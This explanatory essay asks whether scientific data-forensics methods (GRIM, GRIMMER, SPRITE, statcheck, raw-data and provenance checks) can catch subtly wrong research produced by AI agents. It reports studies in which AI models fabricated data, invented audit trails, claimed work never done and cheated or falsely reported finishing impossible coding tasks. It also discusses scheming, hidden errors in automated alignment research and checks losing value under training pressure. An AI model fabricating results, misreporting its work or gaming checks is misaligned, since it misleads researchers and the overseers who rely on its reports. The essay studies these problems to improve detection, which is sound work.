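# Can scientific fraud detection methods catch subtly wrong outputs from AI systems?

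## Scientific data forensics and subtly wrong AI work: the basic ideas

Scientific data forensics is the practice of checking reported research results for signs that they were not produced in the way the report describes. A well-known case involved Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist and dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In 2011, three junior researchers there wondered why Stapel's students got so much better results than they did. Sijtsma, who took over as dean when the affair broke, recalls their question in *Lessons from the Past and Current Integrity Challenges* (2026): "Are they so smart or are we so dumb?" The three went through the data and found an entire row of scores that was identical in two different studies, which does not happen by chance when two groups of people answer. They told their head of department, who confronted Stapel, and he confessed within a weekend.

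By then the fraud had run for at least fifteen years. In a 2013 statement, Levelt and the two other chairs of the investigating committees counted 55 fraudulent papers and another 10 with serious evidence of fraud. Stapel had 70 co-authors, and reviewers for mostly leading journals had read the work. The chairs wrote that among all these people "no suspicion of fraud whatsoever arose". (At least two earlier groups of whistleblowers had raised questions, but nobody followed them up.) Yet the papers contained results that Sijtsma calls unlikely on their face, such as huge effects and neat linear trends from one experimental condition to the next, and a deliberate check would have found what these expert readers missed.

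What the three researchers ran was a forensic test: a check of whether reported results could plausibly have come from the process that supposedly produced them. They could run it because they had raw data, meaning the individual records, such as each participant's answers. Readers of a journal usually get only summary statistics, the means, standard deviations, test values and p-values that the authors computed from those records. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.)

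Many forensic tests need only the published numbers. Motulsky, in *Book Review*, discusses a 2025 handbook of these tests by James Heathers, who helped develop several of them, and describes their purpose as checking whether the numbers add up. Researchers can check more when they have the raw data. Samsa (2024), in *Fabrication in a study about honesty*, divides this work into three steps, which are verifying the raw data file, that the file used for the analysis follows from it, and that the analysis was appropriate. Where there was no outside source for comparison, Samsa judged the raw file by its internal consistency and plausibility.

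A failed test does not show what went wrong. The cause may be fabrication (inventing data), falsification (altering real data or selectively dropping some of it), or a typing error. Motulsky notes that Heathers warns readers against treating an inconsistency as proof of misconduct.

These methods may have a new use because AI agents, systems that run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, now write complete research papers. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 15 papers each on open problems proposed by scientists, mostly from US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's logs. They still looked like research papers. The worry is subtly wrong output, meaning work that a competent reader would accept on inspection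 but whose conclusion is false or unsupported.

### Four ways a result can be wrong

Simple arithmetic can show that some reported numbers are impossible. In 1981 the cardiology researcher John Darsee published a family tree in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which a 17-year-old father has children aged 8, 7, 5 and 4, which means he had the oldest at nine. Wolfgang Stroebe and colleagues used the case in a 2012 review of scientific frauds as an example of what reviewers at good journals let through. Univers' *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"* quotes their review.

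An AI benchmark score can fail in the same way. For a program that sorts medical images into diseased and healthy, sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it gets right, specificity is the share of healthy cases it gets right, and accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right. Accuracy is a weighted average of the other two, so it must lie between them. A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% cannot go with an accuracy of 93%, whatever the mix of patients. In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) found this problem in a highly cited paper on using AI to classify skin lesions. They tried several charitable readings, including that two of the scores had been swapped, but none fitted the stated set of test images. People wrote that paper, but an AI agent reporting its own benchmark results could make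 the same mistake.

Other numbers are possible but statistically implausible, because they would require an extreme coincidence or an unrealistically good method. For example, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön published two articles in *Science* with nearly identical graphs that supposedly showed measurements of different devices. This is arithmetically possible, but real measurements contain random noise, which is very unlikely to repeat from one device to another.

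Several teams using machine learning reported almost perfect prediction of premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, using a dataset with only 38 premature cases and 262 others. Another group rebuilt the methods of 11 such papers and could not reproduce the scores. The most likely explanation was data leakage, in which the teams had generated artificial variants of the rare premature cases before dividing the data into training and test sets, so near-copies of training cases ended up in the test set. Fazekas and Kovács later checked one of these papers and found that none of the 918 ways of dividing the original records into five test groups could produce the reported scores. The scores were consistent with a test that also counted the artificial cases. A reader who knows enough about the set-up may therefore be able to prove that a suspicious result is impossible.

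A number can also be possible and ordinary but still not match the underlying records. Before Stapel began inventing whole datasets, he altered individual scores so that the group averages would differ as his hypothesis required. In his memoir, he describes changing an unexpected 2 into a 4. An average calculated from altered scores may look normal, and only the original answers would reveal the change.

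Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found a similar mismatch in the agents' papers from *Into the Unknown*. One paper reported 0.1000 as a tested model's result. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match is a configuration setting, and the human annotators judged that the number did not belong to the result the sentence described. In a literature summary, the records are the publications themselves, and the mismatch is a reference to a work that does not exist. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites the company GPTZero's count of 100 such references in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) says these references are spread thinly over many papers and are more common in fields that adopted AI quickly.

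Finally, work may be coherent but false, meaning that everything in it agrees but the conclusion is wrong. Psychologists published many experiments in support of "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use, while studies that found no effect tended to stay unpublished. Even if each published paper was honest and correctly calculated, the literature as a whole would still mislead. *Dead Science Walking* describes a hypothetical AI system that searches this literature in 2026 for ways to improve self-control. It finds many sources that agree and writes a well-cited proposal, which later systems cite as further evidence. Every reference is real, but the sources appear to agree because the studies that found no effect are missing from the literature.

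A data analysis can have the same defect. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave AI models 7,200 observations from a retailer that set its advertising budget as a fixed fraction of the previous month's sales. Under that rule, shops that sell well get more advertising the next month and then keep selling well, whether or not the advertising does anything. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro touched on the problem in a code comment but ran the ordinary regression anyway. It reported that each unit of advertising money brought in about 11.99 units of sales, a return of roughly 1,099%. Those two figures are consistent (11.99 less the 1 spent is 10.99), the p-value was below 0.001, and rerunning the calculation would presumably give the same answer. But the data do not support the claim that advertising caused the sales.

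The four differ in what a checker has to know. Anyone can find an impossible figure by doing the arithmetic, but spotting an implausible one takes some knowledge of how real data behave, and finding a mismatch takes access to the records. A consistency check can catch all three by testing whether parts of a body of work agree with each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Coherent but false work passes such a check because its parts agree. A checker can catch it only by bringing in a fact about the world, such as the existence of the unpublished experiments, or by seeing why a fact already available matters, as with the retailer's budget rule.

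People easily confuse three separate questions: whether a result was made up, whether an AI made it, and whether it is true. The near-perfect birth predictions were badly misleading, even though they came from human teams who actually ran their programs. An invented number may still happen to be right.

### Where wrong AI work comes from

Plain mistakes seem to account for much of it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had annotators trace 256 numerical claims from 18 of the agents' papers. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five gave a number that existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The rest may not be invented either, since an agent can compute a value without saving it. Sijtsma similarly distinguishes deliberate deception by human researchers, which he considers rare, from unintentional bad practice, which he considers widespread and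 blames on the difficulty of statistics. Mistakes of this kind do not resemble scientific fraud, because nobody has shaped them to look convincing.

A second source is training for approval. People train AI models partly by rewarding answers that look finished, and an invented or oversold result can look more finished than an honest "this cannot be done". *SciIntegrity-Bench* consists of 33 tasks in which admitting failure is the only honest response. For one task, Yang and colleagues supplied a machine-sensor file with column headings but no data. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that were not in the file and issued a maintenance schedule for them.

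All seven models in the study generated artificial data when the real data were missing, though some disclosed it. When the researchers removed the pressure to complete the task from the instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models still generated data just as often, so the drop came mostly from increased disclosure. Yang and colleagues conclude that training has rewarded models for producing outputs and never taught them to withhold one. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment does not test it directly because it varied the instructions and not the training.

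The output here closely resembles scientific fraud because it presents figures with no measurement behind them in the same format as measured ones. The motive can differ, however. Stapel knew that the schools where he claimed to have collected data did not exist, whereas a language model can fill an empty table because full tables are what usually come next, without anything like a plan to mislead. This difference may matter less than it seems for a forensic test, which is applied to the figures and not to the reasons for them.

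The remaining source is deliberate deception, which most resembles fraud in both product and motive. A system deceives deliberately if it represents the truth internally but reports something else in order to create a false belief. This is hard to establish from output alone. When Yang and colleagues asked the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 Pro to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a full procedure, it supplied a centrifuge speed of 4,000 rpm and other missing details, and attributed them to a "literature correlation" step that had not taken place. They call this a false audit trail, and it would certainly hinder a reviewer. The text alone is not enough to tell whether the model was covering up what it had done or just filling in another gap. A deceptive system could also report only genuine numbers and mislead through its choice of analysis, which would make the work coherent but false.

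People can also use AI to commit the old kind of fraud, in which a human intends to deceive. Sijtsma thinks that Stapel, who was not good at statistics, would have been more efficient and more credible with AI's help.

### Measuring how good a test is

A test is useful only if people can act on its warnings, which depends on how many of those warnings are correct as well as how much bad work the test catches. Suppose an editor screens 1,000 papers, of which 20 are fabricated. The base rate, the share of all examined work that is bad, is 2%. The test flags 16 of the 20 fabricated papers. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound ones, so its false positive rate, the share of sound work it wrongly flags, is 5%. Even at that seemingly low rate, only 16 of the 65 flagged papers, about one in four, are fabricated.

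If the same test is run on 1,000 papers of which 840 are bad, about the share that failed in *Into the Unknown*, it flags 672 bad papers and 8 sound ones, so nearly every warning is correct. A test that would wrongly ruin reputations among human scientists could therefore be quite usable on AI agents, purely because the base rate of bad papers is higher.

That base rate is uncertain. Lee and colleagues used an AI judge, and a single unmet integrity condition was enough to fail a paper. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first. The rate also varies by agent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none.

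Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that confirms a number if it can match the number to the right entry in the agent's files. In a fresh sample, human annotators could trace 57% of the numbers the program had left unconfirmed, so reading "unconfirmed" as "false" would have been wrong more often than right.

Many tests give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often summarize how well such a test performs by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the test gives a random bad item a higher score than a random good one. Suppose two bad papers score 9 and 4, and three good papers score 6, 3 and 1. The bad paper scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a bad paper and a good one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not account for the base rate, so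 a test with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms where bad work is rare.

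## Three answers to the question

Researchers give three answers. Some expect forensic tests to work on AI outputs too, because realistic data are hard for both people and machines to invent. Others expect checks to miss the errors that matter most, because AI training removes the errors that checkers notice and leaves the rest. A third group would put less weight on how a result looks and ask for the records behind it. These answers aren't mutually exclusive, and some researchers hold parts of two.

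### Forensic tests will transfer

Faking data well takes a lot of knowledge, which *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) divides into two parts. A fabricator has to know the subject, including what such measurements usually look like, what they correlate with and how often odd values turn up. The fabricator also has to know how much averages and spreads vary by chance from one small group of people to the next, and people tend to get this wrong. When they imagine four coin tosses, for example, they almost never imagine four heads or four tails, although four identical tosses come up one time in eight.

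Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, relied on this weakness in two cases that ended with researchers resigning. In one, the psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues had reported an experiment in which people poured hot sauce for a stranger to eat. Those on a theatre stage poured about 40 grams on average and those in the orchestra pit about 86, which fitted the theory that height makes people kinder. The standard deviations, which measure how much individuals differ within a group, were almost the same in all three groups: 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. With only 15 people per group, they should have varied more. Simonsohn simulated the whole paper, which had three such experiments, 100,000 times, and only 15 of the simulated papers had standard deviations that similar.

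Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models in *TAB-AUDIT*. They study the results tables in papers on language processing, and describe a real table as "the visible trace of an underlying measurement process". Its words (the headings, method names and measures) and its numbers come from the same experiment. A language model can easily copy the words, because the literature is full of similar tables, but the numbers are harder to imitate. Real experiments produce uneven gains, methods that do better on one measure and worse on another, inconsistent decimal places, and differences that are arithmetically consistent because someone calculated them from the same runs.

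Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a small table in which two well-known methods score 71.6 and 76.3 and the paper's own method scores 98.6. The table's arithmetic is correct, allowing for rounding, so a test for impossible numbers would not flag it. But the last row is odd for a table of this kind. To measure this, they use a second language model to calculate separately how surprising the digits and the words are, then take the difference. A large gap means that unusual numbers appear alongside conventional wording. Comparing the two within one table cancels out much of the effect of an unusual topic or a rare method name. A classifier that combined this measure with simpler ones separated invented tables from real ones well, though less well when a newer model had written the fakes.

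This reasoning covers only part of the problem. The trace exists because the fabricator skipped the measurement, as in the fake papers Huang and colleagues built by having a model write up experiments that nobody ran. An agent that runs a real experiment and draws the wrong conclusion from it still reports real measurements, so its numbers don't contain that trace.

The other half of the case is that human experts can examine only a small share of the literature, whereas software such as ImageTwin and Proofig already scans millions of figures for duplication and manipulation. In 2025 Kaurov, of Victoria University of Wellington, and Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, predicted in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* that AI models with enough computing power and access to full texts would soon make a global audit possible. They expect such an audit to find some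 outright fraud and many more ordinary errors. They point to the Black Spatula Project, which tests whether the latest AI models can find mathematical mistakes that human reviewers missed.

Smaller audits of this kind have already begun. *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI* (Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen, 2026) reports that one chemist used an AI tool to examine more than 3,000 papers in the journal *Organic Letters* and found that only 40% had error-free mass measurements. If ordinary errors are that common and a program can find them, the same program should be useful for checking papers that AI agents write, whatever the agents' motives.

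But checking at scale also produces more false alarms, which can outnumber correct warnings where bad work is rare. Kaurov and Oreskes worry that people will misuse even accurate findings, for instance in disinformation campaigns that present ordinary errors as proof that science is broken.

One of their own examples also shows a limit of auditing published text. They studied a widely cited safety review of the herbicide glyphosate that appeared independent, but employees of the manufacturer, Monsanto, had ghostwritten it. Documents from legal proceedings against the company revealed the ghostwriting. A language model could then help trace the review's influence, but checking whether its numbers were consistent would not have revealed who wrote it.

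### The checks will miss the errors that matter

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are much more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They write about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. A leading proposal is to have each generation of AI agents study the safety of the next. The agents would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents was scheming. They discuss human review rather than statistical forensics, but their argument applies to any check with the same blind spots as a human reviewer.

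Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus when they see one, even though it is hard to specify what makes it a picture of a bus. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it.

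Safety research contains at least two important tasks of this kind. One is judging the relevance of stand-in measures, such as a system's behaviour in honesty tests, which researchers use because they can't safely give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm. Another is combining many uncertain findings into one estimate. Even jobs that look crisp have fuzzy parts. An agent that probes another model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the scenarios and how to interpret the results. Running the regression on the retailer's advertising data is crisp, but deciding whether it supports a causal claim is fuzzy.

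Bowkis and colleagues then give several reasons why errors in such tasks would be harder to find in AI work than in human work. The main one is optimisation pressure. If the people judging a model's work during training can't reliably tell right from wrong, training for their approval removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent starts out making 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 50. If training removes 45 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, the agent makes only 55 errors, but reviewers would miss 50 of them, or 91%, up from 50% before training.

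This alone doesn't mean AI work would be worse than human work, because total errors have fallen. It would be worse only if training also created new hidden errors. That could happen if a confident wrong answer gets more approval than an honest report of failure, which Yang and colleagues suspect has happened with current models.

The argument also assumes that later checks have the same blind spots as the judges used in training, but forensic tests often have different ones. Stapel's reviewers did not compare rows of scores across studies, though a program given his data could have done so in seconds. A check not used in training may therefore keep much of its value, at least until developers start training models to pass it.

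A second reason is that AI errors may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such mistakes may be easy to correct once someone finds them. A program can also search every file name, even if a reviewer wouldn't think to. Unfamiliar errors are a bigger problem for forensic tests that rely on human habits. A test for excessively even numbers works because people think chance is more even than it is, and a language model may not share that habit. Simple arithmetic tests don't have this weakness, because they check whether a reported average is mathematically possible, regardless of who reported it.

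AI errors may also tend to occur together, because many agents may share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), training data and training process. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the system is scheming and each paper has a 20% chance of missing it. If the papers fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a wrong theory makes every paper miss the scheming, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Each paper could be correct within its stated uncertainty while the overall assessment is far too confident.

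Consistency checks don't help here and could do harm, because ten papers that share a false assumption will tend to agree. How often this would happen is unclear, since Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how correlated AI errors are. Human researchers also share theories and training, as the literature on ego depletion shows. A laboratory could use agents from different developers, which would remove the shared weights but probably leave a lot of shared training text. Correlated errors do help a checker in one way, because finding the error in one paper shows where to look in the others.

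Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review carefully. Their arguments may eventually become too hard for any human to follow, which would make human review completely ineffective, but that is a prediction about much more capable systems.

Scientists have always made hidden errors, and most fields progress anyway because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues agree but argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. Their most alarming conclusion depends on this premise, which doesn't hold for most work that AI systems do. If an agent wrongly predicts that a new alloy will be strong, someone can make the alloy and test it. The argument still gives reason to expect hidden errors in such fields, but they are more likely to waste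 time and money until someone finds them than to cause a catastrophe.

The argument doesn't require an AI system that sets out to deceive. This affects the choice of checks, because a search for hidden plans would find nothing if the agent has simply learned to write work that people approve of. Bowkis and colleagues cite misbehaviour that falls short of scheming. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues add that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so their case is mostly a forecast. To test it, they propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses AI to help find them.

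### Ask for the records instead

A checker can ask how a result was produced, since its appearance can mislead. *AI时代，我们需要什么样的学术规范* (崔, 陈 and 王, 2026), a set of researchers' accounts from the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily*, includes an example from Liu Xiaoming of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who reviews for academic journals. A submitted paper used traffic data from a city's roads, and its curves were as smooth as a textbook example. Real traffic data are rougher because of sensor errors, clock drift, road restrictions and weather. Liu asked for the original sampling rate and how the authors had handled missing values, but got no direct answer. Liu thinks the more common problem today is real data that someone has had AI "rebuild" by removing noise, filling gaps and smoothing jumps. Each point then looks reasonable, but the data as a whole no longer reflect what happened.

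In 2012, Simonsohn was already arguing that journals should require authors to post raw data by default, with exceptions for cases such as proprietary data or data that could identify participants. He argued for this even though he had found both of his cases from published means and standard deviations.

One of Simonsohn's reasons is that raw data can clear people as well as incriminate them. A suspicious table may result from a typing error, or from scores that really do have an unusual distribution. Once Simonsohn had the data from the hot sauce paper, he could rule out reporting errors. He also reran the simulations using the actual scores instead of bell curves, and the similarity was still extremely unlikely. He mentions another case in which he is almost certain of fraud but has no raw data, so he can neither confirm the suspicion nor clear the author.

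Raw data also contain patterns that averages hide. In a study by the psychologist Dirk Smeesters and colleagues, participants stated how much they would pay for each of two very similar T-shirts. People who would pay a lot for one should usually pay a lot for the other. When Simonsohn ran the question himself, the two prices were strongly correlated (0.80). In the suspicious data the correlation was −0.67, so people who offered more for one shirt tended to offer less for the other. Smeesters's participants also showed no preference for multiples of five, which people in other pricing studies strongly favour. A fabricator who posts raw data has to get all these patterns right, which is much harder than inventing a believable average.

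(When Simonsohn asked other researchers for their data, the most common reply was that the data no longer existed. He heard about stolen laptops, failed hard disks and corrupted spreadsheets, which he took as a further reason for journals to keep copies.)

Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen, of the University of Sheffield, want materials science journals to require the files that instruments produce. Researchers often study a material by scattering X-rays off it and recording the pattern of peaks. They can submit this pattern as a plain text list of numbers, which is easy to edit. In well under an hour, Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen got an AI tool to write code that removes unwanted peaks and fills the gaps with believable background noise. The instrument's own file also contains calibration parameters, detector settings and collection times, and a forger would have to make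 these match the altered pattern.

They call older fraud tests, such as the search for non-random digits, obsolete against generative AI, but they offer no test of this strong claim. They still value checks based on physics. For example, the Kramers–Kronig relations link how a material absorbs light to how it bends light, so an invented spectrum that violates them is physically impossible, however realistic it looks.

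Other recent proposals concern researchers' own notes. The bioinformatician Ziemann (2026) called for stricter enforcement of laboratory notebooks after news of AI-faked data. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work. Such a record could help with errors that raw data cannot reveal. If an agent tried twelve analyses and reported the most flattering one, the data file would look the same as if it had tried only one.

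AI can fake records too. In *How AI will end science fraud* (2026), the science journalist Leonid Schneider warns that AI tools can generate perfect research data, "even raw data, out of thin air", though he adds that AI can also find tiny duplications that expose a fake. Provenance, the recorded history of a result, is therefore most useful when the producer could not have written it. A log that the computer keeps automatically, and that the agent cannot edit, is much better evidence than a notebook the agent fills in after the fact, which is just more output from the same agent. The invented "literature correlation" step in Kimi's laboratory procedure shows what such output can look like.

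In mathematics and some kinds of programming, people can use a proof that a computer can check instead of trusting records. If the proof is valid, it doesn't matter who wrote it or how convincing it looks. But most empirical claims can't be proved this way, and a valid proof establishes only the statement as formally written, which may differ from what its readers have in mind.

Some errors, such as the false conclusion about the retailer's advertising, remain even when the records are complete and genuine. Spotting them takes the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get wrong.

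### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help to settle:

- How well have forensic tests caught known fraud by humans? If they have mostly caught careless fabricators, there is less to transfer to AI.
- Do fabricated AI results carry detectable traces? Huang and colleagues expect them to, because a model that invents numbers has skipped the measurement. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen think that generative AI has already defeated some of the older tests.
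- Do unintended AI mistakes show up as inconsistencies? An audit like the one that Kaurov and Oreskes predict would find many of them if so. Bowkis and colleagues expect the most important mistakes to be errors of judgement, which need not contradict anything else in the work.
- What happens when the producer knows the test, or when developers train a model against it? A check that works today because nobody has optimised for it may stop working once they do.
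- How much more can a checker catch with raw data, code and logs? Simonsohn's cases suggest that the gain is large for human fraud, but an AI agent may be able to forge some of these records, and genuine ones can still accompany a false conclusion.

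## How the main forensic tests work

### Averages that cannot exist

The simplest forensic test, GRIM (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Heathers developed it with Nick Brown. Granularity is the size of the steps in which a number can change. In *The GRIMMER test*, Anaya (2016) illustrates granularity with the basketball player Magic Johnson, whose recorded vote total for Most Valuable Player in 1983 was 304.5, although votes come in whole numbers. An impossible average is harder to notice than an impossible total, because averages of whole numbers usually have decimals.

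Suppose 28 people each give a whole-number rating from 1 to 7, and a paper reports their mean rating as 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. To two decimal places, a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and the next possible total, 146, gives 5.21, so no set of 28 ratings has a mean of 5.19.

If n people have a mean of M, rounded to two decimals, their total must lie between n × (M − 0.005) and n × (M + 0.005). The mean fails if that interval contains no whole number. Here the interval is 145.18 to 145.46, so the mean fails.

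Two-decimal means have 100 possible endings, from .00 to .99. With 28 people, only 28 of these can occur, so a mean that someone invents without checking has about a 28% chance of passing. With n people the chance is about n/100, so half of invented means pass with 50 people and all of them pass with 100 or more. At that size the test is useless unless the paper reports a third decimal, which raises the limit to 1,000. Checking several means also helps. If someone invents four means for groups of 28, the chance that all four pass is 0.28⁴, or about 0.6%.

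A failed GRIM test is reliable only if the checker's assumptions hold. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists five: the scores are whole numbers, the mean is a direct average of them, the checker has the right sample size, the number of decimals is clear, and the rounding is conventional. Ages often violate the first assumption because some researchers record them in fractions of a year. A dropped zero can also change the result. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the researchers rounded to one decimal, but impossible if they meant 3.40.

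The condition about direct averages came up in a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic, Sakaluk, found several apparently impossible averages by treating each man's score as a single rating. The experimenters, Wisman and Shrira, replied that each score combined two or three ratings, so the right divisor was two or three times the number of men. With that divisor, some of the averages became possible. The 5.19 above also becomes possible if each of the 28 scores is an average of three ratings, because there are then 84 ratings and 436/84 is 5.19.

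The same commentary describes a trial of relaxation for cancer patients that reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 for two groups of 40, on a scale made up of eight yes-or-no items. The nearest totals, 227 and 231, give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which conventionally round up to 5.68 and 5.78. Both means therefore fail. But a program that cuts off the third decimal would print exactly the reported figures, so these two failures would be weak evidence by themselves. (The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values.)

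GRIM applies directly to AI benchmarks, because a model's accuracy is the mean of many scores of 0 or 1. Suppose an agent reports 86.9% accuracy on 150 test items. That score is impossible, because 130 correct answers would give 86.7% and 131 would give 87.3%. It becomes possible if the agent averaged three runs, since 391 out of 450 is 86.9%. A percentage with one decimal is as precise as a three-decimal mean, so this check works for up to about 1,000 items. An invented score on 150 items has a 15% chance of passing.

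Checkers can do more when a paper gives several scores for the same test. For a program that sorts cases into diseased and healthy, accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and many other measures depend on two unknown counts, the number of diseased cases and the number of healthy cases the program got right. Fazekas and Kovács go through the possible pairs of counts and look for one that reproduces every reported score after rounding. If no pair does, the scores cannot all have come from the described test.

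This gets harder when researchers divide the data into groups, test on each in turn and report the average. Even with five groups of about 10 diseased and 10 healthy cases each, there are roughly 10 billion combinations to try. Fazekas and Kovács use integer programming, which can determine whether any whole numbers satisfy a set of linear conditions without trying every combination. In one of their examples, with about 1,500 cases in five groups, an average sensitivity of 0.7391, specificity of 0.8741 and accuracy of 0.8290 are compatible. Changing the accuracy to 0.8280 makes them incompatible. The method handles only these three measures and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

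Fazekas and Kovács's software, *mlscorecheck* (2023), needs the scores, the rounding precision and a description of the experiment. They say that their test has no false positives, in the sense that a failure proves that either the scores or the assumed set-up is wrong. But a checker who guesses the set-up wrongly can still accuse a sound paper. In *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer give a worked example in which correct scores averaged over five groups failed because the checker treated them as scores from one pooled test set. They recommend a separate verdict of "not assessable" for reports that give too little information to check.

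### Standard deviations, possible datasets and p-values

GRIMMER, which Anaya introduced in 2016, extends GRIM to standard deviations. Anaya used a computer to list the possible variances (squared standard deviations) for small sets of whole numbers and found that they follow a repeating pattern with gaps. For five numbers, the list begins 0, 0.16, 0.24, 0.4, 0.56. Knowing the mean rules out more values. For example, a variance reported as 0.2 could be 0.16 or 0.24 rounded, but neither is possible if the mean is 1.0.

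Five whole numbers with a mean of 1.0 add up to 5. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their mean, so for it to round to 0.2, the squares must add up to between 5.75 and 6.25. The squares are also whole numbers, so their sum must be 6. But a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the sum of the numbers and the sum of their squares must also be both odd or both even. The sums therefore cannot be 5 and 6, and no five whole numbers can have this mean and variance.

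(The calculation divides by n. Most papers divide by n − 1 when they compute a standard deviation, so the checker has to know which formula the authors used.)

GRIMMER shares GRIM's conditions and is also weaker when the standard deviation is large, because squaring it magnifies its rounding error. A standard deviation of 1.00 could come from any variance between about 0.99 and 1.01, whereas one of 10.00 could come from any variance between 99.9 and 100.1. With two decimals, the test catches almost nothing once n times the standard deviation exceeds about 100. For 28 people, that happens at a standard deviation of about 3.6. Ratings from 1 to 7 can't have a standard deviation that large, but data such as symptom counts often do.

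SPRITE (Sample Parameter Reconstruction via Iterative Techniques) finds datasets that could have produced a given set of summary statistics. *Recovering data from summary statistics* presents it as a way for reviewers and readers to see what the original answers might have looked like. The program starts with any set of n scores that has the right mean. It then repeatedly moves one score up and another down by the same amount, which leaves the mean unchanged, until the standard deviation also matches. Running it many times gives many candidate datasets.

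Suppose 20 people answer on a scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 2.00 and a standard deviation of 2.20. These figures pass GRIM, but only one set of answers fits them: sixteen people chose 1, one chose 3 and three chose 7. A reader can compare that set with the rest of the paper. If an AI agent reported the same two figures for a judge model's grades of 20 essays on the same scale, and wrote that most of the essays were about average, its description would be wrong, because sixteen of the essays must have received the lowest grade.

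SPRITE searches by trial and error, so its failure to find a dataset doesn't quite prove that none exists. A newer algorithm, CLOSURE, reconstructs every dataset that fits the reported statistics, and is available in the package *unsum* by Jung (2025). Neither method is very informative for large samples or wide scales, because a huge variety of datasets will fit.

Statcheck looks for p-values that don't follow from the test results beside them. Suppose a psychology paper reports "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03". Here t measures the difference between two groups relative to the noise in the data, and 28, the degrees of freedom, reflects the number of people. Together they determine the p-value, which should be 0.07. Because 0.05 is the conventional limit for statistical significance, the mistake would change the paper's conclusion. Statcheck labels this a decision error to distinguish it from harmless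 discrepancies.

Statcheck reads results automatically, so it can work on a very large scale. Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, ran it on 167,318 psychology articles and extracted 688,112 results. These came from only 50,845 of the articles, because statcheck recognises only the standard format of the American Psychological Association and does not read tables. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. The p-value of .03 above would be right for a one-tailed test, which counts differences in only one direction, so statcheck allows for this if the article mentions such a test. A fabricator who invents the t-value and calculates the p-value from it by computer will always pass.

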